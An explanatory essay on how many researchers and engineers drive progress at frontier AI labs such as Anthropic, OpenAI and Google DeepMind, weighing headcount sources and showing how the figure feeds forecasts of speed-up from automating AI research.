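# How many researchers drive progress at frontier AI labs?

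## What does "a few hundred researchers" count, and where does the figure come from?

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Their researchers and engineers look for better ways to build and train those models. Many forecasters expect AI systems to take over this work. To estimate how much larger the research workforce would then become, they need to know how many people do the research now. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length essay on the near future of AI, gives a prominent figure of a few hundred researchers and engineers at a leading lab, and perhaps a thousand across all labs.

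Aschenbrenner describes an AI researcher's job as reading the literature, coming up with ideas, writing experiments to test them, interpreting the results and starting again. Suppose a researcher thinks that a small change to a model's structure would reduce the computing power needed to train it. She writes the code, trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and judges whether the difference would hold up in a far larger model. Her thinking, coding and judging are research labour, the work that people or AI systems put into AI research. The chips that train the two small models supply experiment compute, the computing power that a lab uses to test ideas. If the change works, it is algorithmic progress, an improvement in AI that comes from better methods and software, with hardware held fixed. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and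 Davidson (2025) count nearly everything except the chips as "software", including a model's structure, its training method, ways of finding good data and the programs around a model that let it use tools. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

An automated researcher is an AI system that can do the whole job of a human researcher at a lab. Eth and Davidson's standard is a system that could replace any remote research worker at the companies advancing the state of the art. The AI agents working in the labs in 2026 do not yet meet that standard, but there are a great many of them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering there at any one time in August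 2026, and OpenAI's figure of 5.7 agent workdays per human researcher per day in its research organisation. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked across the company as a whole. Nobody can convert these figures directly into numbers of researchers, because an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's, and people still set the higher-level directions. When Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024, counting people came much closer to counting all research labour.

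A lab with automated researchers would need computing power to run both the researchers and their experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the chips that run the researchers, and its author warns that a shortage of experiment compute could still hold progress back. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far extra research labour can make up for scarce experiment compute. It could do so quite easily in their baseline model, but hardly at all in an alternative model that allowed for the growing demands of experiments at the frontier. So even if the headcounts are exactly right, a workforce a thousand times larger would not necessarily make progress a thousand times faster.

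### What Aschenbrenner claimed

Aschenbrenner's wording changes each time he uses the figure. He first writes of "a few hundred researchers and engineers at a leading AI lab", and compares them with an automated workforce more than 100,000 times as large. A few pages later he drops the engineers and writes of a few hundred human researchers. Later still, he says it takes "only a few hundred top researchers" at a lab to sustain the current rate of algorithmic progress, which he puts at half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a threefold gain in efficiency. Each of these groups is smaller than the one before, but Aschenbrenner treats them as one population. A reader can safely take only an order of magnitude from the phrase, meaning hundreds of people rather than tens or thousands.

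Aschenbrenner's figure of perhaps a thousand people across labs comes from his reply to an objection by his friend James Bradbury. Bradbury asked why the academics working on machine learning, who number at least in the tens of thousands, contribute so little to progress at the frontier if more research labour would speed it up so dramatically. His own explanation was that they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner answers that the teams inside the labs do most of the work, and he gives other reasons why academics contribute little. He thinks the academics number in the thousands when adjusted for quality. Until recently most of them did not work on large language models, and those who did had no access to the labs' detailed knowledge of training.

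The quality adjustment supports his case less than his points about what academics work on and what they know. Even a few thousand academics would outnumber a thousand lab researchers several times over, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that the academics probably don't substantially outnumber the labs' teams. The other two points also explain why he counts only people inside the labs.

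He also writes that research effort at a given leading lab may have grown tenfold over four years, "from 10s to 100s of people working on relevant stuff". He hedges this claim more heavily than the rest, and adds that even a tenfold increase is unclear after adjusting for quality.

Aschenbrenner gives no source or method for any of these headcounts. A note at the front of the essay says that he used to work at OpenAI and that the essay draws on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip" (talk in San Francisco). Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, adds that he had belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, and had since founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence. Axios cautions readers that he is not a disinterested party. This matters less for the headcounts,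 because a former employee can make a decent guess at how many colleagues did research, at least at his own lab, and an error of a factor of two or three would barely affect a comparison with a workforce 100,000 times as large.

Press reports from shortly before the essay support the rough scale. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic had 300, with both companies growing fast. Two to four hundred researchers and engineers would have been between a quarter and a half of OpenAI's staff, which is believable, and most or all of Anthropic's.

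The essay's introduction also contains a better-known use of the phrase, where Aschenbrenner says that only "a few hundred people", chiefly lab employees and others in San Francisco, have "situational awareness", meaning that they foresee what AI is about to do. This figure counts people who hold a particular view, so it could include an investor who has never trained a model and would leave out an OpenAI researcher who expects progress to stall. The group probably overlaps heavily with the labs' research staff, but the figure doesn't show how many researchers a lab has.

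### Which people belong in the count

Most disagreements over the number come from people counting different populations. Four of them matter here, from the widest to the narrowest.

| Population | Who belongs to it | Someone the next row leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers worldwide | Anyone who does AI research, in a university, a company or elsewhere | A university researcher who works on image recognition |
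| Total headcount of the labs | Everyone the labs employ | A lawyer or a salesperson |
| Technical staff | Researchers and engineers of all kinds | An engineer who installs a lab's product at a client's office |
| Frontier researchers | Researchers and engineers whose work improves a lab's most capable models | |

The groups in the table don't nest perfectly, since a lab's total headcount includes lawyers, who aren't AI researchers. But each step down the table removes people whose work has little to do with progress at the frontier.

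Eth and Davidson estimate the widest population, all AI researchers in the world, from conference attendance. In 2023, total attendance at 14 major AI conferences was 63,000, and the largest, NeurIPS, drew 16,000. Some people went to more than one conference, so the number of different people who attended was at least 16,000 and at most 63,000. Eth and Davidson think it was closer to the top of that range. They assume that a sizeable minority of AI researchers attended at least one of the 14 conferences that year, and conclude that the world has hundreds of thousands of AI researchers.

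If 50,000 attendees made up a quarter of the field, the field would have 200,000 members. If they made up a tenth, it would have 500,000. The attendance figures are fairly firm, but the share of researchers who attend is a guess, and halving it doubles the estimate. This uncertainty matters little here because Eth and Davidson do not use this population as the workforce that AI would replace. They write that the vast majority of these researchers are not working to improve state-of-the-art capabilities. They suggest that such work may be too hard for many researchers, and that specialists in other areas would struggle to retrain for it.

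Total headcount also misleads, because it includes sales staff, who make up a growing share of the labs' recruitment. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, found in job advertisements that sales and related roles had risen within a year from 17% to 31% of open positions at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. The mix of advertised jobs can differ a good deal from the mix of existing staff. Epoch AI also found that the increase was concentrated in technical roles that help clients use AI. A count of technical staff would include people in these roles, who may well be engineers, even though their work does not improve the next model.

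*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is no more exact than Aschenbrenner. It compares a future AI workforce with "the thousands of researchers that frontier companies currently employ", but does not say who counts as a researcher. The scale deserves some trust because the co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The difference from Aschenbrenner's thousand may reflect two years of hiring, a broader definition, or both.

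### The hard cases

Even if the figure is meant to count only "frontier researchers", it isn't obvious who qualifies. Anthropic's *Join our team* page includes some jobs that are hard to classify. One is for a TPU kernel engineer, who writes the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on Google's AI chips, and another is for a software engineer who builds research tools. Neither job need involve new ideas about how models learn, but faster kernels let a lab run more experiments on the same chips, and better tools save researchers time. A good reason to count both is that Eth and Davidson's automated systems have to perform every task in AI research and development, including this engineering, and a fair comparison should cover the human jobs those systems would take over. By that reasoning, Aschenbrenner's first wording, "researchers and engineers", is the right one.

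Safety researchers are harder to classify. Aschenbrenner's former team studied how to control AI systems rather than how to make them more capable. But safety researchers did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and Eth and Davidson list that method among the biggest software advances in language models. Anthropic advertises for a research scientist in reward models, which score another model's answers during training, and that work could make models easier to control or more capable. The case for counting a software engineer in "safeguards" is weaker if the job is to block misuse of a finished model.

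The count leaves out most product engineers but includes those who build the software around a model that turns it into an agent, because Eth and Davidson treat this "scaffolding" as part of AI software.

Data contractors also complicate the count, because they are not on a lab's payroll. Chan and colleagues note that AI progress has historically relied heavily on internet data and expert demonstrations. A lab can pay outsiders to write those demonstrations. A count of employees would include the engineer who builds the interface for collecting human data but not the contractors who use it. Counting all the contractors as frontier researchers would inflate the total with people who never choose or interpret an experiment, but excluding them leaves out part of the labour that improves the models.

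Researchers also differ in quality. Aschenbrenner believes that some researchers and engineers produce ten times the progress of others with the same computing power. Suppose a hypothetical lab has 300 people, 30 of whom are ten times as productive as the rest. If an ordinary researcher supplies one unit of research labour, the lab has 570 units, and the 30 supply more than half of them. The whole lab is then equivalent to only 57 top researchers. Aschenbrenner imagines each automated researcher as the equal of Alec Radford, one of OpenAI's most productive scientists, so a consistent comparison should count the human workforce in Radfords too. In this example, that would make the human workforce about five times smaller and the expansion from automation about five times larger.

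### Level and growth

Forecasters use headcounts in two ways, and an error that makes a headcount unusable for one can leave the other unaffected. They use the level of the workforce, meaning its size at one date, as the baseline for estimating how many times larger an automated workforce would be. They use its growth rate to estimate how much additional research effort past progress required, and so whether progress would speed up or slow down if AI systems improved themselves.

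Analysts who define "frontier researcher" differently can still agree about growth if the groups they count grow at the same rate. Suppose one analyst counts 30 researchers at a lab in one year and 300 four years later, while another uses a broader definition and counts 60 and then 600. Their counts differ by a factor of two, but both find tenfold growth, or about 78% a year. If the broader definition instead gave 300 and then 900, the final counts would differ by a factor of three, and the second analyst would find only threefold growth. Chan and colleagues make the same point about estimates that use the number of paper authors as a stand-in for research labour. Defining the field too narrowly leaves out neighbouring fields that also drive progress, which makes the estimate of returns to research wrong unless those fields grew at the same rate as the ones included.

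Aschenbrenner's phrase "from 10s to 100s" is much less precise about the growth rate than about the final number of researchers. It could mean growth from 50 to 200 people over four years, or about 41% a year, but it could also mean growth from 20 to 400, or about 111% a year. In either case, the lab ends up with a few hundred researchers.

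## How many researchers do the labs have, and how well can outsiders tell?

Outsiders can find out roughly how many people some of the labs employ, but they have to estimate how many of those people do research. The most reliable total is Anthropic's, about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026. EconoTimes took it from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so the figure deserves more weight than one a journalist heard from an employee. A breakdown of those employees by function would be more useful than any other evidence in this section, but the press accounts of the filing from EconoTimes and from Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, don't give one.

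OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to two unnamed Financial Times sources cited in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026). The new hires were to work largely in product development, engineering, research and sales. That covers most of what a lab does, so we can learn little from this about the share in research. In July, The Information again gave roughly 4,500, though steady hiring towards 8,000 would have brought the total to about 5,700 by then. Hiring may have fallen behind the plan, but I would be slow to conclude that, because the figure was a "quick fact" beside an organisation chart and may have been out of date.

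Google DeepMind's staff are harder to count because the lab belongs to Alphabet and does not report its headcount separately. A September 2025 compilation, drawn mostly from companies that sell workforce data, put the number at about 6,700, but half of its DeepMind data points came from a single source. The compilation also covered Meta's AI division, xAI and DeepSeek, but had too little data to estimate a trend for any of them. Its latest estimate for each was lower than those for the other three labs.

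| Lab | Employees | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 5,300 | 30 September 2026 | Stock-market filing, via EconoTimes |
| OpenAI | About 4,500 | March 2026 | Two unnamed sources, via Tetley |
| Google DeepMind | About 6,700 | September 2025 | Compilation, mostly of vendors' estimates |
| Meta's AI division, xAI, DeepSeek | No reliable count | | |

These totals don't cover the same kinds of worker. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), the Epoch AI study of job advertisements, found 27 openings at xAI for people who produce or label training data, but no dedicated openings of that kind at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. Labs that outsource this work don't have those workers on their payrolls. Google's existing sales organisation sells DeepMind's models, so DeepMind needs fewer salespeople of its own than Anthropic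 does.

### Why counts of the same company disagree

Revelio Labs, a vendor of workforce data, counted 10,021 employees at OpenAI in June 2026. Its figure for the first quarter was 8,532, almost twice what the Financial Times' sources gave in March. The 2025 compilation shows a similar gap. It lists about 7,400 OpenAI employees, well above the press counts of the time. Vendors also disagree with one another, since Revelio's figure for the same quarter as the compilation's was 6,413.

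Vendors can draw on LinkedIn profiles, company surveys and news reports, but they often don't publish their methods. A count of profiles could include contractors who name OpenAI as their employer, or people who left and never updated their page. Revelio's breakdown gives some support to the first explanation, listing 427 OpenAI employees in South Asia, where it puts the median salary at $13,000, and 102 in Sub-Saharan Africa. Some of these people may be contractors who prepare training data. But the two regions make up only about 5% of the total, so removing them would barely narrow the gap.

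There are other reasons to distrust the vendor's figures. Revelio lists OpenAI as "OpenAI Foundation", the name of its nonprofit, and classes it as a financial services firm. It puts 31% of the staff in engineering and splits the rest almost evenly between a sales and marketing group and a finance and operations group. It has no category for research, so the researchers must be somewhere in those three groups, and nobody can work out their number from the published shares.

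The best check on the level of headcount comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and more than 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave with him. Revelio counts 3,124 employees for that quarter. If that were right, fewer than a quarter of the staff would have made the threat, and nobody described it that way at the time. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has also cautioned against the higher estimates.

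Press counts, by contrast, tend to be too low because they go out of date. Epoch AI warns that a staff count in a news report may be months old when the report appears. At a company that doubles every year, a six-month-old count is about 30% too low. But if Revelio's figure of 8,532 were right, the press count of 4,500 would have to be about eleven months old at that growth rate, and people with direct knowledge of the hiring plan would probably have had a newer one. OpenAI's real headcount in March 2026 was therefore probably much closer to 4,500 than to Revelio's figure.

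Epoch AI's companies database, launched with *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), relies on company disclosures and media reports. Its standard of evidence is stricter than the vendors', but it has gaps where nobody has published a figure. When Epoch AI calculated revenue per employee at OpenAI and Anthropic, it filled the most recent gap by assuming that staff had kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. That is reasonable for a rough ratio but would be a poor way to detect a change in hiring, because it assumes the growth rate has not changed. Epoch AI still maintains the database, and the version listed in its *Leading AI companies* dates from 23 November 2026.

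Outsiders can also calculate a company's headcount by dividing its revenue by its revenue per employee, but they need to know which date's headcount was used in that ratio. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) gives $6.6 million per employee for Anthropic. The accompanying comparison with other companies divides the past year's revenue by each company's most recently reported annual headcount. At a company growing as fast as Anthropic, a headcount from the previous December could be half of one from September.

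A subsidiary's accounts can be exact but cover only a small part of the company. Ingham (2026) reports in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* that OpenAI's British arm had an average of 110 employees that year. Scaling that figure up to the whole company would be unreliable, because a foreign office may have a very different mix of researchers and salespeople from the headquarters.

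Organisation charts, by contrast, cover the whole company but name only its leaders. The Information's chart of OpenAI shows a little over 30 people. It can help outsiders see who runs research, but not how many people work under them.

The contributor list of a technical report, the document a lab publishes to describe a new model, comes closer to identifying the researchers who drive progress, because it names people who worked on a frontier model. But an inclusive list may also name someone who spent a week on testing, or a lawyer who reviewed the release, alongside a researcher who spent a year on training. It would still leave out a colleague whose experiments failed or whose ideas will only appear in the next model. Labs also set their own rules for credit, so a list twice as long doesn't show that a lab has twice as many researchers.

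### How fast the totals are growing

The two approaches also give different growth rates. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, OpenAI's staff was growing 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's threefold. In the vendor-based compilation from the same year, the rates were 2.0-fold for OpenAI and 2.4-fold for Anthropic.

Some of this disagreement comes from dates. Many vendors' estimates give only a year, and the compiler assigned those to 1 July. Moving them to another point in the year could change a growth rate by as much as 0.4 (from 2.0-fold to 2.4-fold, for example). That is enough to explain the difference for OpenAI but not quite enough for Anthropic.

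Anthropic's filing now provides a check on these estimates. The company grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, or 2.7-fold a year, which is about midway between the two earlier estimates. If growth was steady, Anthropic had a little under 2,000 employees in September 2025, so the vendors' figure of 2,300 in the compilation was also too high, though by far less than their figures for OpenAI seem to have been.

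In an older press report, *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, Pasricha wrote that OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 late that year, while Anthropic grew from 85 to 300. OpenAI then grew 2.1-fold a year, from 770 in November 2023 to 4,500 in March 2026. Revelio's figures for almost the same period give only 1.6-fold a year.

| Lab and period | Press, company or filing | Wholly or mostly vendors |
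|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 estimates | 1.7x a year | 2.0x a year |
| OpenAI, late 2023 to early 2026 | 2.1x | 1.6x |
| Anthropic, 2025 estimates | 3x | 2.4x |
| Anthropic, end of 2024 to September 2026 | 2.7x | |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 estimate | | 1.4x |

Revelio's count for OpenAI was about four times the press figure in late 2023 but less than twice the press figure in early 2026. Because this ratio fell as the company grew, Revelio's counts made OpenAI's growth look slower than it was.

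Personnel spending is a poor measure of research labour because it can grow much faster than the workforce. Anthropic's personnel expenses reached $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Franzen, and EconoTimes reports that this was a 486% increase on a year earlier, or almost sixfold. Headcount growing at the steady rate above would have risen only 2.7-fold. Stock-based compensation accounted for $1.9 billion of the increase, and its cost can rise with a company's valuation as well as with the number of employees.

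### From employees to frontier researchers

Job advertisements are one of the few public sources that separate research from other work. In early March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related roles made up 31% and 28%, respectively. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3% of its list, which implies about 700 total openings, about 50 of them in research.

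The 7% figure for OpenAI's job advertisements doesn't show what share of its employees are researchers. Denain and Hutcheson note that one advertisement for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none, and that a team with 20 openings might already be large or might not exist yet. Fast growth can also make the two shares differ. Suppose a hypothetical lab with 1,000 employees, 300 of them researchers, advertises and fills another 1,000 jobs, 12% of them for researchers. It then has 420 researchers among 2,000 employees, or 21%, compared with 12% in its advertisements.

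Subject to that caution, the table below gives a rough estimate for Anthropic, whose total is the most reliable. Only the first row comes from a source. The percentages are assumptions, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

| Step | Low | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total headcount, 30 September 2026 | 5,300 | 5,300 | Reported |
| Share who are technical staff | 40% | 60% | Assumption |
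| Technical staff | 2,120 | 3,180 | Calculation |
| Share of technical staff working on the most capable models | 25% | 60% | Assumption |
| People working on those models | 530 | 1,908 | Calculation |
| Share left after excluding safety work that does not improve capabilities | 80% | 100% | Assumption |
| Frontier researchers | About 420 | About 1,900 | Calculation |

The advertisements give some guidance on the first assumption. About a third of the openings are for sales and related jobs. If the same is true of the staff, the other two-thirds must include legal, finance, administration and other workers as well as technical staff, so 60% is a fairly generous ceiling for the technical share. But some of the sales-related jobs are technical, such as those of engineers who install Anthropic's models for clients, so 40% is probably low.

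The second assumption matters most and has the weakest evidence. At 25%, most of Anthropic's engineers would be building products, serving clients or running systems for existing customers, while at 60%, most would be training models or building the tools and infrastructure researchers use. The last assumption reflects the difficulty of classifying safety researchers, some of whose methods also make models more capable.

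If researchers make up the same share of Anthropic's staff as of its job advertisements, 12%, it has 636 of them, which is near the bottom of the range. The true number is probably higher, because researchers were likely a larger share of earlier hires, and Anthropic may advertise some jobs for engineers who make experiments run faster under engineering instead of research. The total would be as low as 420 only if all the low assumptions held, and as high as 1,900 only if all the high ones did. A central guess is about 900, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

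The same shift towards sales affects estimates of growth. Suppose, for illustration, that frontier researchers made up 30% of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2024 (about 280 people) and 17% in September 2026 (about 900). Their number would have grown a little less than twofold a year, while total headcount grew 2.7-fold a year. If research has shrunk as a share of staff, growth in total headcount overstates growth in the research workforce.

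"A few hundred" researchers was a fair description of a leading lab when Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024. Anthropic had only about 940 employees in total at the end of that year, of whom between 75 and 340 were frontier researchers under the table's assumptions. By September 2026, "a few hundred" matched only the bottom of the range, and "roughly a thousand" was a better description of Anthropic. His figure of perhaps a thousand across all labs is probably out of date too, since Anthropic alone may now have that many and OpenAI is about the same size. "A few hundred" could still be right for the narrower group he called "top researchers", but a headcount can't test that because it doesn't measure how good the researchers are.

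## How does the size of the workforce affect the predicted speed-up?

If a leading lab has a thousand researchers instead of a few hundred, the same number of AI researchers is a smaller multiple of the people they replace, so automation looks less dramatic. But forecasters mainly want to know the speed-up, which is the rate of algorithmic progress after automation divided by the rate with human researchers. A threefold change in the headcount could change the speed-up by a factor of three, by much less, or not at all, depending on how the forecaster counts the AI workforce and how much extra research labour helps without more chips for experiments.

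### Counting copies from hardware

Aschenbrenner starts from the tens of millions of AI chips he expected by 2027, counted as equivalents of the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020. Renting an A100 cost about $1 an hour. OpenAI charged about $0.03 for 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) from GPT-4 Turbo, so a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens. If each chip produces a dollar's worth of tokens an hour, 30 million chips produce about a trillion tokens an hour. Aschenbrenner guesses that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the chips would match about 170 million people, which he rounds up to 200 million. He then keeps half the chips for experiments, leaving the equivalent of 100 million researchers working day and night.

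That is about 330,000 times a human workforce of 300, which fits his claim of a more than 100,000-fold increase. It is 100,000 times a workforce of 1,000 and about 33,000 times a workforce of 3,000.

The 100 million is much less certain than the headcount. Aschenbrenner assumes that tokens from the best models will cost about the same in 2027 as in 2024. He reasons that a model trained with 100 times as much computing power would cost about ten times as much to run, but that better algorithms would cancel the increase. His figure for human thought, 48,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, is also a rough guess. Chan and colleagues instead use about 500,000 tokens, the number that AI models produced in runs of up to eight hours on AI research tasks. They estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, enough for 20 million researchers if expert-level systems cost no more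 to run than today's. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

A lab could also run fewer copies of a model at higher speed. Aschenbrenner cites an estimate by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, that a lab can swap k³ copies of a model for one copy that runs k² times as fast. If k is 5, the lab replaces 125 copies with one that is 25 times as fast, which cuts the total amount of thinking by four-fifths. The lab might still accept the trade, because 125 researchers working in parallel will often duplicate each other's work, while one very fast researcher can learn from each result before starting the next experiment.

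### Thirty copies for each researcher

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) defines full automation as the point at which a lab can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour therefore rises 900-fold whether a lab replaces 1,000 researchers with 30,000 AI systems or 3,000 researchers with 90,000. This definition avoids the need to count chips or people.

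An error in the headcount would change when the scenario begins, but not the size of the speed-up. Running 90,000 fast AI systems takes three times as many chips as running 30,000, so a lab with more human researchers would reach the 900-fold mark later, unless it also had more chips.

Davidson and Houlden assume that progress rises with the square root of research labour when experiment compute is fixed. Their 900-fold increase in labour comes from having 30 times as many copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The faster thinking speeds up progress by 30^0.5, or about 5.5 times. Extra copies help less because they get in each other's way, so Davidson and Houlden apply a further exponent of 0.6 to the number of copies. Thirty times as many copies therefore speed up progress by 30^0.3, or about 2.8 times. Multiplying the two gives a total speed-up of about 15 times.

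Davidson and Houlden compare this with estimates from surveys. *AI 2027* derives a 21-fold speed-up from one survey, in which AI researchers thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. Davidson and Houlden settle on a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems may have found the easiest improvements by then.

### Three hypothetical companies

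Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote most of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, with help from the forecaster Eli Lifland. They ask what would happen if a lab's researchers became worse, and compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing power, measured in years of work by an H100, a more recent Nvidia chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
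|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier lab | Similar to a current lab that has hired rapidly | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. He argues that if losing that much labour would slow progress at least tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold. His best guess for AutomatedCorp is a speed-up of about 20 times.

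NormalCorp represents a future company, so its 4,000 researchers aren't evidence about current staffing. Most of them are recent hires, around a core of about 300 more experienced people. The size of the workforce has a modest effect on the predicted speed-up because Greenblatt assumes steeply diminishing returns to adding researchers. He treats the 50-fold increase in staff from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp as about as important as the fivefold cut from NormalCorp to SlowCorp. This amounts to an exponent of 0.3 for the increase and 0.7 for the cut, since 50^0.3 and 5^0.7 are both a little over 3. If NormalCorp had 400 researchers, the exponent of 0.3 would make the speed-up about twice as large.

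The argument fails if today's labs are at a point where losing labour would slow progress far more than adding labour would speed it up. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat field, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the crop but a hundred times the water would hardly improve it. They doubt that AI research is like this, because the computing power it uses grew by more than seven orders of magnitude in 12 years, and they see no sign that labour or computing power is useful only within a narrow range.

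SlowCorp is also weak partly because of the set-up. It has 625,000 chips per researcher, but its staff have to use methods developed for a very different ratio. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have automated more of its experiments and might do much better. This makes Greenblatt's tenfold slowdown, and therefore his speed-up of 20, less certain.

### What a tenfold error in the headcount would do

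Suppose that the rate of progress rises with research labour to the power of 0.4 when compute is fixed, and that a lab can run AI systems equivalent to 300,000 human researchers. The exponent is only illustrative. If the lab has 300 human researchers, automation multiplies its labour by 1,000 and its rate of progress by 1,000^0.4, or about 16. If it has 3,000, automation multiplies its labour by 100 and its rate of progress by about 6.3. Having ten times as many human researchers therefore divides the predicted speed-up by only about 2.5.

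| Exponent on labour | Speed-up from 300 people | Speed-up from 3,000 people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 times |
| 0.3 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 2 times |
| 0.4 | 15.8 | 6.3 | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 times |

Aschenbrenner's forecast implies the lowest exponent, about one-sixth. He expects a million times more research effort to speed up progress tenfold, and calls this conservative. Davidson and Houlden use an exponent of 0.3 for extra copies. With 300 human researchers, raising the exponent from 0.3 to 0.4 doubles the speed-up, the same effect as a tenfold error in the headcount at an exponent of 0.3. A better estimate of the exponent would therefore improve forecasts more than a more exact count of researchers.

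### Does extra labour help when compute is fixed?

Bradbury objects that academics add little to frontier progress because they lack compute, which suggests that the exponent might be close to zero. Aschenbrenner's own figures strengthen this objection. If 15 million chips are kept for experiments and shared among 100 million AI researchers, each researcher gets about a seventh of a chip, which is less than many academics have.

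Aschenbrenner points to differences between academics and lab staff, and also offers a counterexample. He had heard that Google DeepMind had far more experiment compute than OpenAI but did not seem to be finding better algorithms much faster. Even if the rumour was true, it shows only that compute isn't enough by itself, and a lack of compute could still be holding the academics back.

Aschenbrenner's better reply is that AI researchers would waste less compute. He says colleagues at the labs agreed that most projects should need three to ten times less compute if researchers avoided careless bugs, got experiments right the first time and ran only the most informative ones. An intern at a lab told him that a senior researcher kept turning down proposed experiments because he could already predict the results. AI systems that had studied every previous experiment might do this far more often.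 Some important ideas also needed little compute to test. The original Transformer, the design behind current language models, was trained on eight chips for a few days. Aschenbrenner accepts that compute is the most important bottleneck, and claims only that the AI workforce could use it at least ten times as efficiently.

Researchers at the labs disagree about how much waste there is to remove. In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The interviewers described the same scenario, in which 30 copies thinking 30 times as fast replace each employee, and the company has enough extra chips to run them. The interviewees first estimated how much sooner the copies would have finished one of their own projects that had lasted at least a month. They then estimated how long the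 copies would take to make three, ten and 30 years of ordinary progress.

The five interviewees' answers implied that overall AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast. This includes progress from growing computing power, so the speed-up in software alone would be larger. Davidson and Houlden take the geometric mean of the answers, 5, and convert it to about 10 for software, assuming that software accounts for half of recent progress. When the same interviewees estimated each source of improvement separately, their answers implied a software speed-up of 28, almost three times as much. The gap shows how much the answers depend on the wording of the question.

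Most of the five interviewees thought the time and compute needed to run experiments would be the main limit. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. The interviewees expected the largest gains in small experiments, where writing the code often takes longer than running it. Large runs lose little time to bugs because researchers usually test them at a smaller scale first, so Aschenbrenner's three- to tenfold saving may not apply to the experiments that use the most compute. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular use, needs relatively little compute, and one interviewee thought a shortage of talent limited it more than compute did.

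Forethought found these people through its professional networks and warns that their views probably best represent researchers who expect fast progress. Five people from that group can show that informed opinion varies widely, but their average is weak evidence for any particular speed-up.

Small experiments are less useful if their results don't carry over to large models. One interviewee suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback might not improve GPT-2, even though it works on GPT-4. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If so, millions of AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could find many small improvements and miss the most valuable ones.

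### Can labour stand in for compute?

Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company replaces one input with another when their relative price changes. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, and a lab responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips. When it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits what labour can achieve, however much is added. At exactly 1, progress rises with labour at a constant exponent, as in the table of exponents above.

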